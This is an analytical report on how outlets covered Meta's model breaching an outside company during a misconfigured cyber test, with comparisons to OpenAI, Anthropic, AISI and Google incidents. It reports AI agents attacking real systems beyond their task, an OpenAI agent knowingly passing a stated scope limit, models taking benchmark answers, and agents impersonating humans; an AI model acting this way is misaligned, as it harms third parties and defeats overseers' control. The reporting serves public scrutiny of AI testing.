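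| CyScenarioBench: scenarios in which the model got an initial foothold | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

By Meta's figures, the model had become good at breaking into systems but rarely finished a long attack. It completed one scenario, and only once in 20 attempts. It also trailed its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on CyberGym and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.8 percent, though each developer used its own set-up. On ExploitGym, the benchmark whose answers OpenAI's models took from Hugging Face, Muse Spark 1.1 solved five of 869 tasks within two hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216.

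Irregular reached similar conclusions. It reported in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the original model solved four of six hard or expert tasks at least once but could not complete a full attack. It found in *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the newer version was strong on well-defined tasks but weak at sustaining a long operation. It reported a success rate of 75 percent or higher on the atomic tasks, well above Meta's 67.0 percent. Neither company explained the gap. Irregular may have been describing the model's stronger categories, since Meta recorded 91.7 percent on network attacks but only 47.8 percent on evading detection.

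Irregular judged that neither version materially altered the threat from hackers, but cautioned that its results did not measure how well the models would do in real attacks. If The Information's source is right, Muse Spark 1.1 had by then carried out a real attack in one of Irregular's tests, apparently without anyone noticing. Its success is less surprising than it sounds, because breaking into a poorly secured website takes little more than gaining an initial foothold. The model could already do that in six of ten simulated scenarios, which were probably harder.

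Meta's marketing disclosed less than its technical report. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* told customers that the model "operates within safe margins" on cybersecurity, which was consistent with Meta's rating for the product with safeguards. But labs weaken or remove safeguards for cyber evaluations, so the technical report's finding that Meta could not rule out "high risk" is more relevant to the breach.

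SiliconANGLE did ask whether Muse Spark 1.1 could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. It said the answer was unclear and offered the model's score on a general coding benchmark as a clue. Meta's July report had more direct evidence. Its CyberGym and ExploitGym results suggest that the model could often reproduce a known flaw from a description but could seldom turn one into a working attack.

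## "Rogue" model or human error: how outlets explained the breach, 5 to 8 August

Every outlet compared here reported that a set-up error had put Meta's model on the internet, but they disagreed about how much the error explained. Fortune and TechSpot said in their headlines that the model had gone "rogue", while NPR called the breach human error. Reporters were working from Meta's three sentences and Irregular's short reply, so their accounts differed mostly in which fact they put first and which verb they used for the model's actions.

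### The headlines

The Information, which broke the story, did not use the word "rogue" in its headline or opening. It reported the set-up error in the second paragraph. Gold's story for CNN had an equally plain headline but began, "Add Meta to the list of companies with AI agents going rogue."

On Thursday afternoon, the headline on Osmonbekov's article in Fortune said Meta had admitted that "its agents have gone rogue", and on Friday TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) used almost the same wording. Both headlines misreport the admission. Meta had admitted that its model exploited a vulnerability in someone else's service, but the quoted parts of its statement don't include "rogue" or any similar word. Osmonbekov's article uses "rogue" only in the headline, and the body refers to "unexpected autonomous behavior" instead. Editors often write headlines, so Osmonbekov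 may not have chosen the word.

The Wall Street Journal attributed the word "rogue" to Meta. Its opening, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Meta AI Model Hacked Outside Company, Adding to Concerns Over Rogue Bots*, reported Meta as saying that a model "went rogue during cybersecurity testing, slipped onto the internet" and hacked an outside service. CBS News did not use the word in its headline or first sentence, though the article's page included a video about Anthropic with "went rogue" in the title.

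Irregular made the mistake, but none of these headlines attributed the breach to it. Engadget came closest, with a summary blaming "a blunder by its evaluation partner". The BBC's report, which Jamal reposted in *Meta says AI model accessed the internet and hacked another firm*, also began with the cause, "an issue during an evaluation by an independent testing company". The Next Web's *Meta’s AI model hacked a real company during a safety test* (2026) mentioned the misconfiguration just under its headline, but called the breach an "escape".

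| Outlet | The act, as the headline put it | First mention of the set-up error | Meta's case beside OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Gold | Model "hacked another company" | Second paragraph | Calls them similar |
| CBS, CBS News | Model "breached a third-party company" | Second paragraph | Counts them together in the first sentence |
| Reuters, 8:07 pm Wednesday | Model "hacks another company" | First sentence | Lists both |
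| Reuters, 12:39 am Thursday | Model "hacks another company" | Second paragraph | Separates them |
| BBC, Jamal | Model "hacked another firm" | First sentence | Lists both |
| The Next Web | Model "hacked a real company" | Summary under the headline | Calls the disclosures "almost identical" |
| Fortune, Osmonbekov | Agents "have gone rogue" | Second paragraph | Says they "aren't identical", but not how |
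| AP, Ortutay | Model "hacked another company" | Third paragraph | Groups them early, describes OpenAI's later |
| TechSpot | Model "went rogue" | Second paragraph | Separates them |
| NPR, Huo | Meta AI "breaches external firm" | Headline | Separates them |

A reader's first impression also depended on which outlet's headline they saw. The Argentine newspaper La Nación ran Ortutay's text under AP's full headline, which ended with "worries about bots going rogue". ABC News ended the headline at "worries about bots", and another copy of AP's story had a headline giving a "misconfiguration" as the cause. The Pakistani newspaper The News also put the misconfiguration in its headline on the early text from Reuters (2026).

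### AP's "on its own"

AP opened its story by reporting that Meta said its model "accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company". Two paragraphs later, Ortutay gave Meta's actual explanation, that a misconfiguration by Irregular had allowed the model online. Both can be true if "on its own" means only that nobody told the model to use the internet. But many readers would take the phrase to mean that the model had got past some barrier, especially since the same sentence also mentions "AI models going rogue".

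The phrase has some basis, since Irregular told NPR that the way onto the internet was easy to find, which suggests that the model did have to find it. But AP attributed the phrase to Meta, whose statement had instead emphasized a mistake that let the model out.

The paragraph in between makes the misreading more likely by describing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as "going beyond humans' instructions to access the web". That fairly describes how OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, but it poorly describes Anthropic's incidents, in which the connection was already open and the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. Before readers reached the misconfiguration, they had read about three companies' models apparently forcing their way online, when only OpenAI's had done so.

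AP used the phrase again near the end of the story, reporting that OpenAI's technology "apparently decided on its own to target Hugging Face". The phrase fits much better there, because OpenAI had not chosen that target and its models had broken out to reach it.

Many outlets republish wire stories, and many people read only the opening. ABC News used AP's first sentence as the summary under its headline. La Nación's summary said Meta had revealed that the model "autonomously accessed the internet", which is even further from what Meta said. The full AP article was better than its opening, and a patient reader could work out most of what had happened from it. Ortutay quoted AISI's explanation that testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber filters, and included responses from OpenAI and Anthropic about AISI's tests.

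### How Reuters and NPR separated the cases

In the first sentence of its 8:07 pm version, Reuters blamed the breach on "an error" by Meta's testing partner. A longer version a few hours later moved the error down a paragraph and ended the first sentence with fears about whether developers can contain their systems. But Reuters also added the clearest comparison in the early coverage, writing that the incidents at Meta and Anthropic "stemmed from configuration errors", whereas OpenAI's agent had "independently exploited a previously unknown vulnerability" to get online.

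Reuters mistakenly left Meta out of the first half of that comparison, writing that the errors had given "Anthropic's models" internet access, but its next paragraphs made clear that Meta's model had got online in the same way. A reader who stopped there would still have understood why the breaches at Meta and Hugging Face were different kinds of failure, which a reader of CNN's whole story would not.

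CNN's summary made OpenAI's breakout sound like a set-up error, the reverse of the mistake in AP's opening, which made Meta's breach sound like a breakout. CNN reported that Meta blamed "an inadvertent error during testing", similar to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC7 San Francisco carried a longer version of CNN's text as *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). In its statement, though, Meta had compared its model's exploit, not Irregular's error, with earlier cases. CNN then quoted Irregular's denial that there had been a sandbox escape, which AP left out.

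NPR made the distinction most firmly. On 8 August the host, Scott Simon, asked how this could happen when "we keep hearing that it's still under human control". Huo answered that it was "basically human error" and that Meta's model "did not hack its way out of the sandbox". Huo said OpenAI's incident was different because it "did kind of go rogue". NPR's report of 1 August, which Michigan Public carried as *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), had made a similar distinction. It attributed Anthropic's hacks to human error and called them "not of the same gravity" as OpenAI's.

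Huo's answer explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it then attacked a real company. When Simon asked what the agent did after it got out, Huo could describe only what Anthropic's models had done, because Meta would not give details. Huo also said that Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's models before they could get the test answers. According to OpenAI, however, the models did take test solutions from Hugging Face's database, so this description made OpenAI's incident sound milder than it was.

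TechSpot reported in its headline and first paragraph that Meta's model had gone rogue, and described the labs as "losing control of their AIs". But further down, it reported that OpenAI's incident "was different". According to TechSpot, OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for more than four days, gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, and enrolled 181 devices under their control in its network. No one has reported Meta's model doing more than breaking into one company and changing its internal systems.

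These comparisons all treated OpenAI's case as the attack on Hugging Face. But on 4 August OpenAI had disclosed another breach, which happened in Irregular's tests and had the same cause as Meta's. It is therefore more useful to compare the two kinds of incident than to compare OpenAI with the other labs. Osmonbekov's article shows how easily the two kinds can be confused. It said the Claude models had exploited "weaknesses in their testing environments", although Anthropic had reported an open connection. It also said the three companies' incidents "aren't identical", but then described a similarity, that all had happened in tests rather than in products on sale.

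By the following Monday, some coverage no longer distinguished between the incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed Meta with OpenAI, Anthropic and British government researchers at AISI, and said their disclosures showed that some models "tried to cheat" and used tricks such as impersonating humans. Nobody had reported either behavior in Meta's model. Cheating describes what OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, and the impersonation happened in AISI's test.

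### What "escape" implies

The Next Web described Meta as admitting to "the same kind of escape" as its rivals and wrote that the gap in the sandbox "let the model slip out". Calcalist's headline also described the model as escaping. This wording is defensible in ordinary English, since an animal that wanders through an open gate has escaped. In TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, Alex Goller of Illumio similarly compared the breach to leaving the door open and "being surprised when the cat walks out".

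But readers who had just heard about OpenAI's models breaking out of a sandbox would probably assume that Meta's had done the same. In Goller's comparison, the fault lies with whoever left the door open. The Next Web's word "escape" makes the model sound cleverer than the evidence suggests. TechRadar itself mixed the two explanations, calling the Meta case an "accidental escape" and adding that models get out of test environments because "they are designed to do exactly that". But OpenAI did not ask its models to break out, and Meta's model did not need to break out at all.

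### The experts and what their claims rest on

Osmonbekov interviewed two outside experts. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, a firm that helps companies manage software vulnerabilities, criticised Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for not monitoring the tests in real time. She said she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" the behaviour.

Her criticism was well founded in Anthropic's case, because the company had just disclosed that an April incident went unnoticed until July. In its statement, Meta showed that it had missed its own breach but did not say for how long.

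Irregular later said in its defence that real attacks don't stand out in a hacking test, but that doesn't fully answer Moussouris. Goller recommended in TechRadar that companies watch for unexpected outgoing traffic, which is a simpler check and the one that exposed AISI's agents.

Moussouris also asked what chance other organisations have of containing these models if the labs can't. Her argument applies better to OpenAI, whose models got past a real barrier, than to Meta, because a customer that correctly disconnected its test machines would have avoided Irregular's mistake.

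The other expert, Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, told Osmonbekov by email that trust in the leading models "has been eroded" and predicted "direct customer business issues" for the labs. He also said "definitively" that security was becoming more important when companies choose technology suppliers. An analyst who follows corporate buyers may well know this, but the article cited no survey, named customer or lost contract to support it. The day after the story broke was also too early to test his prediction about lost business.

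NPR's main expert claim is harder to check because Huo didn't name the researchers behind it. Huo said they worry less about agents going rogue than about hacking skills falling "into the wrong human hands", such as those of scammers and hostile governments. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* (2026) did quote someone with that view, Dray Agha, a senior manager at the security company Huntress, who said the threat was "human malice, supercharged by AI scale and speed". The reasoning is that a model that reaches a real website by accident during a test attacks whatever it finds, while a criminal with the same model can choose valuable victims and keep attacking.

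Not all researchers rank the dangers this way, so Huo should have written "some researchers" rather than "researchers". On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at level 2 of its scale for loss of control. It did not cover Meta's incident, but it shows that some specialists took the models' own conduct seriously.

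Live Science rightly noted that Meta's incident came from a misconfigured test and not from a model breaking out by itself. But it overcorrected by assuring readers that in all three companies' cases the models "didn't operate without supervision". Supervision should mean that somebody would notice a model attacking a real company, and although people had set up the tests, nobody at Anthropic or Meta noticed at the time.

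### Does "rogue" fit Meta's model?

Whether the model went "rogue" depends on what the word means. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* said safety researchers use it mainly for specification gaming, in which a system achieves its literal goal by a route its designers did not want. The popular meaning is more dramatic. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, described a widespread belief that AI systems are ignoring their makers and following their own agendas. The Institute for Security and Technology used a simpler test, stressing that "no one had specifically authorized those actions".

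The word "rogue" fits by that last test. Neither Meta nor Irregular meant the model to attack an outside company, but it did. If Irregular's August account covers Meta's case, the model also went somewhere its instructions had not sent it. A human security tester who broke into the wrong company would be held responsible, even if someone else had left confusing instructions. A practical reason for using a strong word is that the victim suffered a real break-in, regardless of how the model interpreted it.

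Anthropic's later reruns strengthen this case, because its models often carried on despite growing evidence that the target was real. An honest mistake about their surroundings could not explain everything the Claude models had done, and it may not explain everything Meta's model did.

The model's task was to hack, which counts against calling it "rogue". If Meta's model had the same briefing as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, the briefing also indicated that it could not reach any real system. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Claude treated real systems "as part of the exercise". OpenAI wrote that its model attacked a real website, "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment". Attacking a real system by mistake is different from defying the people who assigned the task. Nobody has reported any sign that Meta's model had a goal beyond its test.

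The crucial question is whether Meta's model recognised that its target was real and carried on, and Meta has not said. Google says its own model stopped each time, once after guessing passwords to get into a protected system, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs. Even the written reasoning of Meta's model might not settle the question, because Anthropic found that it had trusted such reasoning too much.

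Calling Meta's model "rogue" therefore asserts more than anyone outside Meta and Irregular knew. The word fits OpenAI's models at Hugging Face much better. "Human error" is also incomplete, because it explains the open connection but not the attack. Reuters' 8:07 pm version opened with an accurate sentence that used neither term and was no longer than the alternatives. It said that the model had hacked another company after a tester's error gave it internet access.

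### The critics of "rogue", and the replies

Objections to the word "rogue" began before Meta's case. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* collected headlines about Hugging Face, including one in which the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle said that a model "went rogue". It also reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had called the coverage abysmal.

Fortune published its own criticism of the phrase "going rogue" less than 17 hours after Osmonbekov's article. Ahmed (2026) argued in *‘Going rogue’* that the phrase is "convenient for the technology companies", because people who think of AI agents as autonomous will hold their makers less responsible. Ahmed, Fortune's editorial director for Europe and the Middle East, did not mention Meta or the headline Fortune had run the previous afternoon.

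He quoted Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who said that human-sounding language makes AI systems harder to control. Seth also told the BBC that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That goes too far, because Anthropic told its models to find a flag in a simulation, and nobody told the model that published malicious software in a public registry to do so.

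Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, blamed OpenAI for encouraging accounts that made its models sound human, because its own reporting treated them as the main actors. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, written after OpenAI published its full findings, Eryk Salvaggio preferred "off leash" to "rogue" and listed the human decisions that "rogue" hides: OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards, given them tasks that no model had ever solved, and left them a route to the internet through a software supplier.

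One piece of evidence in the same essay supports the "rogue" description. An OpenAI agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", then noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded that it should continue. Human decisions had created the conditions, but the agent had also recognised a limit and gone past it. The case for calling Meta's model rogue would be much stronger if Meta's retrospective contained a similar statement from its model.

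Newport, a computer scientist, is one of the few critics who included Meta. He explained that a hacking agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and feeds back the result. He argued that the model produces plausible steps, which may include ones that no sensible person would permit. He compared this to strapping a weed cutter to a dog. If the dog then damaged cars in the street, he argued, the owner would be negligent, and it would be wrong to say the dog had "gone rogue".

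The charge of negligence fits a tester that never checked whether its sandbox was closed. Newport's technical explanation is less convincing as a complete account. If Google described the incidents correctly, its model stopped when it identified its targets as real. That would be hard to explain if models could produce only plausible steps, with no sense of what was permitted.

The critics' main worry, that "rogue" excuses companies, also applies differently to Meta, which did not use the word. Meta blamed a contractor's misconfiguration, so "human error" was the more convenient explanation for the company, as long as the error was Irregular's. The Next Web noted that Meta's phrasing "spreads responsibility between tester and tool". That leaves out Meta, which built the model and hired the tester. An article that blamed only "human error" could therefore hide Meta's part as much as one that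 blamed only a "rogue" model.

Casey Newton had already answered some of the critics in late July, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepted that language that makes AI sound human can obscure the role of the people who build it, but thought critics were using that argument to avoid facing the danger. He argued that the labs are responsible for what their models do and that the models "are not fully under the control of their makers". He was writing about the Hugging Face incident, where the evidence for both claims is strong. Meta is likewise responsible for what its model did, but whether the model was fully under its control depends on what information the model had.

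Calling a model "rogue" may also give a company only limited legal protection. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that courts don't recognise excuses like "AI did it" and that whoever operates a model would probably be liable for the damage. He was talking about Anthropic's incidents, and in the same comment warned that AI agents will "go rogue" without proper controls. He evidently saw no conflict between using the word and holding companies responsible. But his legal point leaves open who counts as the operator when a lab supplies the model and a contractor runs the test.

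Willison files all these incidents under "accidental cyberattacks", a label that describes a real attack without implying that the model had a motive. It suits what Meta has disclosed better than "rogue" does, but is less suitable for the AISI agent that invented people to win over a software maintainer. In September he also used the term "rogue agents", for OpenAI models that had spent weeks exchanging messages through public wikis.

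## Whether Meta was the third

Most outlets said Meta was the third, but they were counting different things. Some counted AI labs, one counted admissions and another counted break-ins, and these counts don't all give the same answer.

### Four versions of the count

In the headline on Osmonbekov's article, Fortune called Meta the "third major AI lab" to admit such an incident. TechSpot called it the "third AI giant in two weeks". The Next Web described the disclosure as the "third such admission from a major lab in as many weeks". CBS News wrote that it was "the third time in recent weeks" that an AI model had improperly accessed another company.

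The intervals TechSpot and The Next Web gave are roughly right. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Meta confirmed its own breach 15 days later, on 5 August. That is one day more than TechSpot's two weeks. The Next Web's three weeks is less exact, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made their announcements in three successive calendar weeks.

CBS's phrase "in recent weeks" is a bigger problem because CBS used it to date the break-ins, not the announcements. Anthropic had already dated its earliest incidents to April, and Meta had given no date.

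The table shows how Meta's place changes with the unit, using what each organisation had made public before Meta's confirmation.

| Unit | Total before Meta | Meta's place |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs that had disclosed a break-in | 2: OpenAI and Anthropic | Third |
| All organisations that had disclosed attacks by models under test | 3: the two labs and AISI | Fourth |
| Admissions by AI labs | 3: two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic; 4 with OpenAI's update of 28 July | Fourth or fifth |
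| Incidents in which a model broke in | At least 5: Hugging Face, Anthropic's three and OpenAI's second case | Sixth or later |
| Companies broken into | At least 4: Hugging Face and Anthropic's three | Fifth or later, or a repeat |
| Separate causes | 3: the flaw OpenAI's models exploited, Irregular's open connection and AISI's deliberate internet access | No new cause |

Fortune and TechSpot counted the AI labs that had disclosed a break-in, and by that count Meta was the third. Their wording ("to admit") made the basis of the count clear. Leaving out AISI was also reasonable, since it is a government tester and its agents' attempts had failed. TechSpot mentioned the AISI case further down, but as another incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5.

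The Next Web's version is slightly wrong. OpenAI had published its second admission on 4 August, so Meta's was at least the fourth from a major lab.

CBS was much less accurate. Anthropic alone had reported three incidents, each with a different victim, so Meta's was at least the sixth known case of a model breaking into another company. CBS probably counted the companies that had made announcements but used the word "time". That small slip in wording would have led a reader to conclude that AI models had broken into only two companies before Meta's did.

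The number of victims is the hardest to establish. OpenAI's models had also used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and counting those services as victims would double the minimum from four to eight. But Irregular's account of 14 August suggests that Claude, an OpenAI model and probably Meta's model all attacked the same little-known website. If so, Meta's disclosure added no new victim, though reporters could not have known that in the first week.

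### One tester behind most of the cases

The labs had announced five break-ins before Meta's, and four of them involved test environments from Irregular. Meta's did too, making it five out of six. Irregular immediately told reporters that Meta's incident was the one Anthropic had already described, and both TechSpot and The Next Web printed that remark below their counts of three.

Several reports support a conclusion better than one only if each could have turned out differently from the others. Irregular left the internet connection open in tests it supplied to several labs, so several labs were likely to have a breach to report. If more labs had used those tests, the number of reported breaches would probably have been higher, even if the models were no more dangerous.

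The Next Web still argued that three admissions in three weeks from three of the biggest labs pointed to "a systemic weakness rather than a run of isolated slip-ups". The industry's testing of these models probably does have a systemic weakness, but Meta's case is poor evidence for it. AISI's case, which The Next Web left out, is better evidence because AISI was a different tester and its agents got online for a different reason. OpenAI's own sandbox had failed in a third way, so three testers in all had failed to keep models away from outsiders.

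Semafor made the shared cause its main point on 7 August, writing that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular. Fortune's headline named the same three companies, but it included OpenAI because of the attack on Hugging Face, in which Irregular had no part, while Semafor was referring to the case OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. Someone who read both could easily have thought that Irregular was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

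The specialists Semafor interviewed disagreed about how widespread the problem is. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described keeping models offline during a test as a matter of "basic control measures", which makes the incident one company's failure to take a simple precaution. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another firm that tests models before release, suspected that the field needs new best practices. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in the subject, but the AISI case supports the view that the problem extends beyond one company.

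The labs' own failures are a little more independent of one another, because each lab could have checked whether the test machines were offline. Anthropic accepted in July that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and said both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left ambiguity about how to run tests that typically do have internet access. That account doesn't fit well with a single wrong setting. If it is accurate, several labs separately failed to settle a basic question with their contractor, and the number of labs involved is some evidence about the labs, though not about their models.

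### What similar behaviour can show about the models

The shared set-up also makes the cases more useful, because Irregular's tests gave models from different companies much the same opportunity. Anything the models did in common is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one company's training. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all attacked real organisations that nobody had meant them to attack.

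How much follows from that depends on how many models had the same opportunity and did not attack. Ten attacks would clearly show that the labs' models share a tendency if only ten runs had reached the real website, but not if a thousand had. Nobody has published this number. Anthropic's 141,006 runs cover many exercises, and in most of them Claude may never have encountered a real target. The labs have described the runs that went wrong, which naturally look alike.

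The exercise also pushed every model towards the same behaviour. Opus 4.7, the Claude model that attacked the real website, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. Anthropic reported in its September assessment that when it restarted the model partway through with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Much of the model's behaviour therefore came from the instructions and the coincidence of names, which Meta's model may also have faced.

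But training must matter too, because models behaved very differently in the same environment. Anthropic built an imitation of the faulty exercise, a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and ran several of its models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

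AISI's test comes closest to a fair comparison between labs, because AISI gave seven models the same challenges and counted the runs that stayed within bounds too. Nine of the ten runs that went out of bounds were Mythos 5's. If AISI had published only those ten runs, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have looked much more alike than they were.

The similar behaviour in Irregular's tests is therefore decent evidence that no lab's safety training could be relied on to keep a model from attacking a real website during a hacking exercise. It is little help in judging how often that happens, or whether Meta's model is better or worse than its rivals. Each model's response to signs that the target was real is more informative, but Meta has not said how its own model responded.

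### Google's disclosure on 18 September

On Friday 18 September, six weeks after the Meta story, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed it the same day. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, carried a statement from Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering. She said the model had found public information online and guessed credentials to get into three websites that it thought were part of the test.

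The details closely resemble the earlier cases. Gemini was playing a capture-the-flag exercise, and Sabin reported that its fictional target shared a name with a real business. Gemini entered one system by trying passwords until one worked, and the other two with login details it had found in a public repository. Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the incident had the same cause as the other labs' incidents. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* noted that Google had named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini, so Google was no more open than Meta on those two points.

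Some of the victims may also be the same, though no outlet has reported this. In their first accounts of Irregular's tests, Anthropic and Google each described three victims, and OpenAI and Meta each described one, for a total of eight. If the owner of the one little-known website is a victim in all four accounts, and the accounts don't otherwise overlap, there were only five victims.

Reporters differed on whether Gemini knew its targets were real. McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, wrote that the model "quickly pivoted to a real target" when it realised it was connected to the internet, which makes the attack sound deliberate. According to Adkins's statement, the model believed the websites were part of the test, and TechSpot reported it that way. McKay was summarising the Journal, but the passages Willison quoted from it don't mention the model realising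 it was online.

### Google's reasons for keeping quiet

Google had known since late July, when "all relevant labs were notified", according to Irregular's spokesperson. That was before Meta's confirmation on 5 August. Google then said nothing in public for about seven weeks, until the Journal contacted it. TechSpot's headline said Google had kept the hacks quiet "for months", which is too long if it means the time since Google found out, though the hacks themselves were four months old.

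Google told the Journal that its model had done no harm and had stopped by itself. According to McKay, it told The New York Times that the episode did not demonstrate "model misalignment". Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, quoted Adkins as saying that "the model acted appropriately". Google made sure that the three companies knew, and it reportedly told federal authorities.

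This argument has some merit. A developer would want a model to stop, and Kerns reported that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered. The victims, who had the most urgent need to know, were told.

Still, this reasoning is a weak rule for disclosure. Guessing passwords until one works is a break-in, even if the intruder leaves promptly. The rule also makes disclosure depend on whether the model behaved well, and lets the company that built the model judge that. McKay pointed out that outsiders can hardly ever verify a model's explanation of its own actions. Anthropic had also been reassured when a model stopped, until its reruns suggested that the model may have stopped by luck. Google has not reported any such reruns.

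Google's reasons also don't address the delay in discovering the intrusions. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google learned of it in July. McKay wondered why, if the model had realised its mistake, the researchers took until midsummer to notice. Even if Gemini was not misaligned, other labs and testers could have learned from that delay.

Jack Cable, chief executive of the AI security company Corridor, told the Journal that Google seemed to be hiding "behind the norms that have been created in vulnerability disclosure". Under those norms, someone who finds a flaw in a company's software tells the company privately, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals hear of it. This protects the victim and would justify withholding the three companies' names, but not the fact that a model had attacked them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published accounts without naming the victims.

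### Order of disclosure and order of events

Fortune's and TechSpot's count remained correct after the news about Google, because Meta was still the third lab to admit a break-in. But models from at least four labs had already carried out break-ins when the two outlets published. The next table lists the four labs' cases from Irregular's tests, leaving out Hugging Face.

| Lab | Date of the break-ins | When the lab learned of them | When they became public | What brought them out |
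|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Its own review |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August | Its own post, after Irregular's warning |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July | 5 August | A leak to The Information |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | The Journal's reporting |

Meta comes third here too, although Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. Meta's position depended on Google staying silent. If Google had published within six days of hearing from Irregular, as OpenAI did, Meta would probably have been fourth, and reporters would have described it that way in their early August headlines.

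An order based on disclosure dates therefore mostly reflects how quickly each company spoke, or how quickly a reporter found out. This puts companies that disclose early at a disadvantage. Anthropic searched for incidents and was called the second lab in headlines, while Google stayed off the list for seven weeks because it had decided its own case did not count. The list also can't show how many labs have had a break-in, since it leaves out any lab that has kept one secret. Many companies develop AI models, and only three had disclosed a break-in before Google, but Sabin wrote in September that Google had been "one of the only AI labs" yet to disclose one.

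The order is different if the incidents are ranked by the date of the break-in. Google's cases in May came before the July attack on Hugging Face, which started the count. Anthropic's earliest known case was from April until it found a fourth incident, from January. Meta has not said when its model broke in, so its place in the order is unknown.

Willison's blog shows how easy it is to mistake the order of disclosure for the order of events. Willison created the "accidental-cyberattacks" tag on 5 August, when OpenAI's second case made the incidents hard to keep track of. After Meta's confirmation, Willison joked that "Google Gemini really needs to catch up", and on 18 September wrote that it "finally caught up". Gemini had broken into three companies more than two months before the first joke, and by then Google had known about the break-ins for about a week.

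The tag is more useful for following the news than for counting attacks. Nine of its 20 posts are at least partly about Hugging Face, and one is about Meta's breach. The tag also goes beyond Willison's definition, which covers only attacks that happened while a lab was testing a model's hacking ability. By October it included 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the US State Department. It also included a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public software library, which outside researchers revealed in September. That attack came before the one that put OpenAI first in everyone's count, and OpenAI had not disclosed it.

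The September coverage mostly dropped the numbering and described Meta's part less exactly. Kerns wrote that Google followed OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not mention Meta. The Straits Times reported that Meta had said in August that its incident involved no "sandbox escape or sophisticated cyberattack". That denial came from Irregular, the contractor whose mistake had caused the breach, and the published parts of Meta's statement contain nothing like it.

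## The Senate letter, the incident databases and the wait for Meta's full account

On 5 August Meta promised a full retrospective on the breach, but none had appeared by 5 December. In the meantime, a US senator, two public databases of AI incidents and several security specialists examined the breach. They had little information beyond Meta's three sentences, the leak and what Irregular chose to publish.

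### The letter to Zuckerberg

Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August with 18 questions for Meta and asked for written answers by 7 September. Her office released the letter.

She wanted federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure, and argued that Congress should not wait for a worse incident to set them. She rejected Meta's excuse, writing that misconfigurations by testing partners are "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Meta had blamed Irregular, but she asked several questions about Meta's own rules for isolating and monitoring a test, and whether its staff had followed them.

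Her account is weaker than her questions. She wrote that the models had made "successful efforts" to gain unauthorized internet access from several sandboxes. That fits OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, but Irregular had left the connection open, as she had acknowledged a paragraph earlier. She also described "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" across the three companies. Malice implies a wish to do harm, and nobody has reported that Meta's model had one.

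The questions covered most of what Meta had left out. Blunt Rochester asked what exactly Irregular had set up wrongly and which outside systems the model could have reached, including critical infrastructure. She requested a time-stamped account from the model's first unauthorized action to the repair, including the dates Meta detected the activity and told the victim. She also asked whether Meta had informed any federal agency, and whether any of its models had got into outside systems before.

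On the model's conduct, she asked for its full instructions and the complete transcripts. She also asked whether the task could be solved as designed. A model that finds no permitted solution has more reason to look for a forbidden one, as some of AISI's agents did after a faulty prompt. Another question was whether Meta had rerun the model from earlier points in the test. Anthropic published the results of such reruns on 9 September, two days after Meta's deadline, and they overturned part of its own July account.

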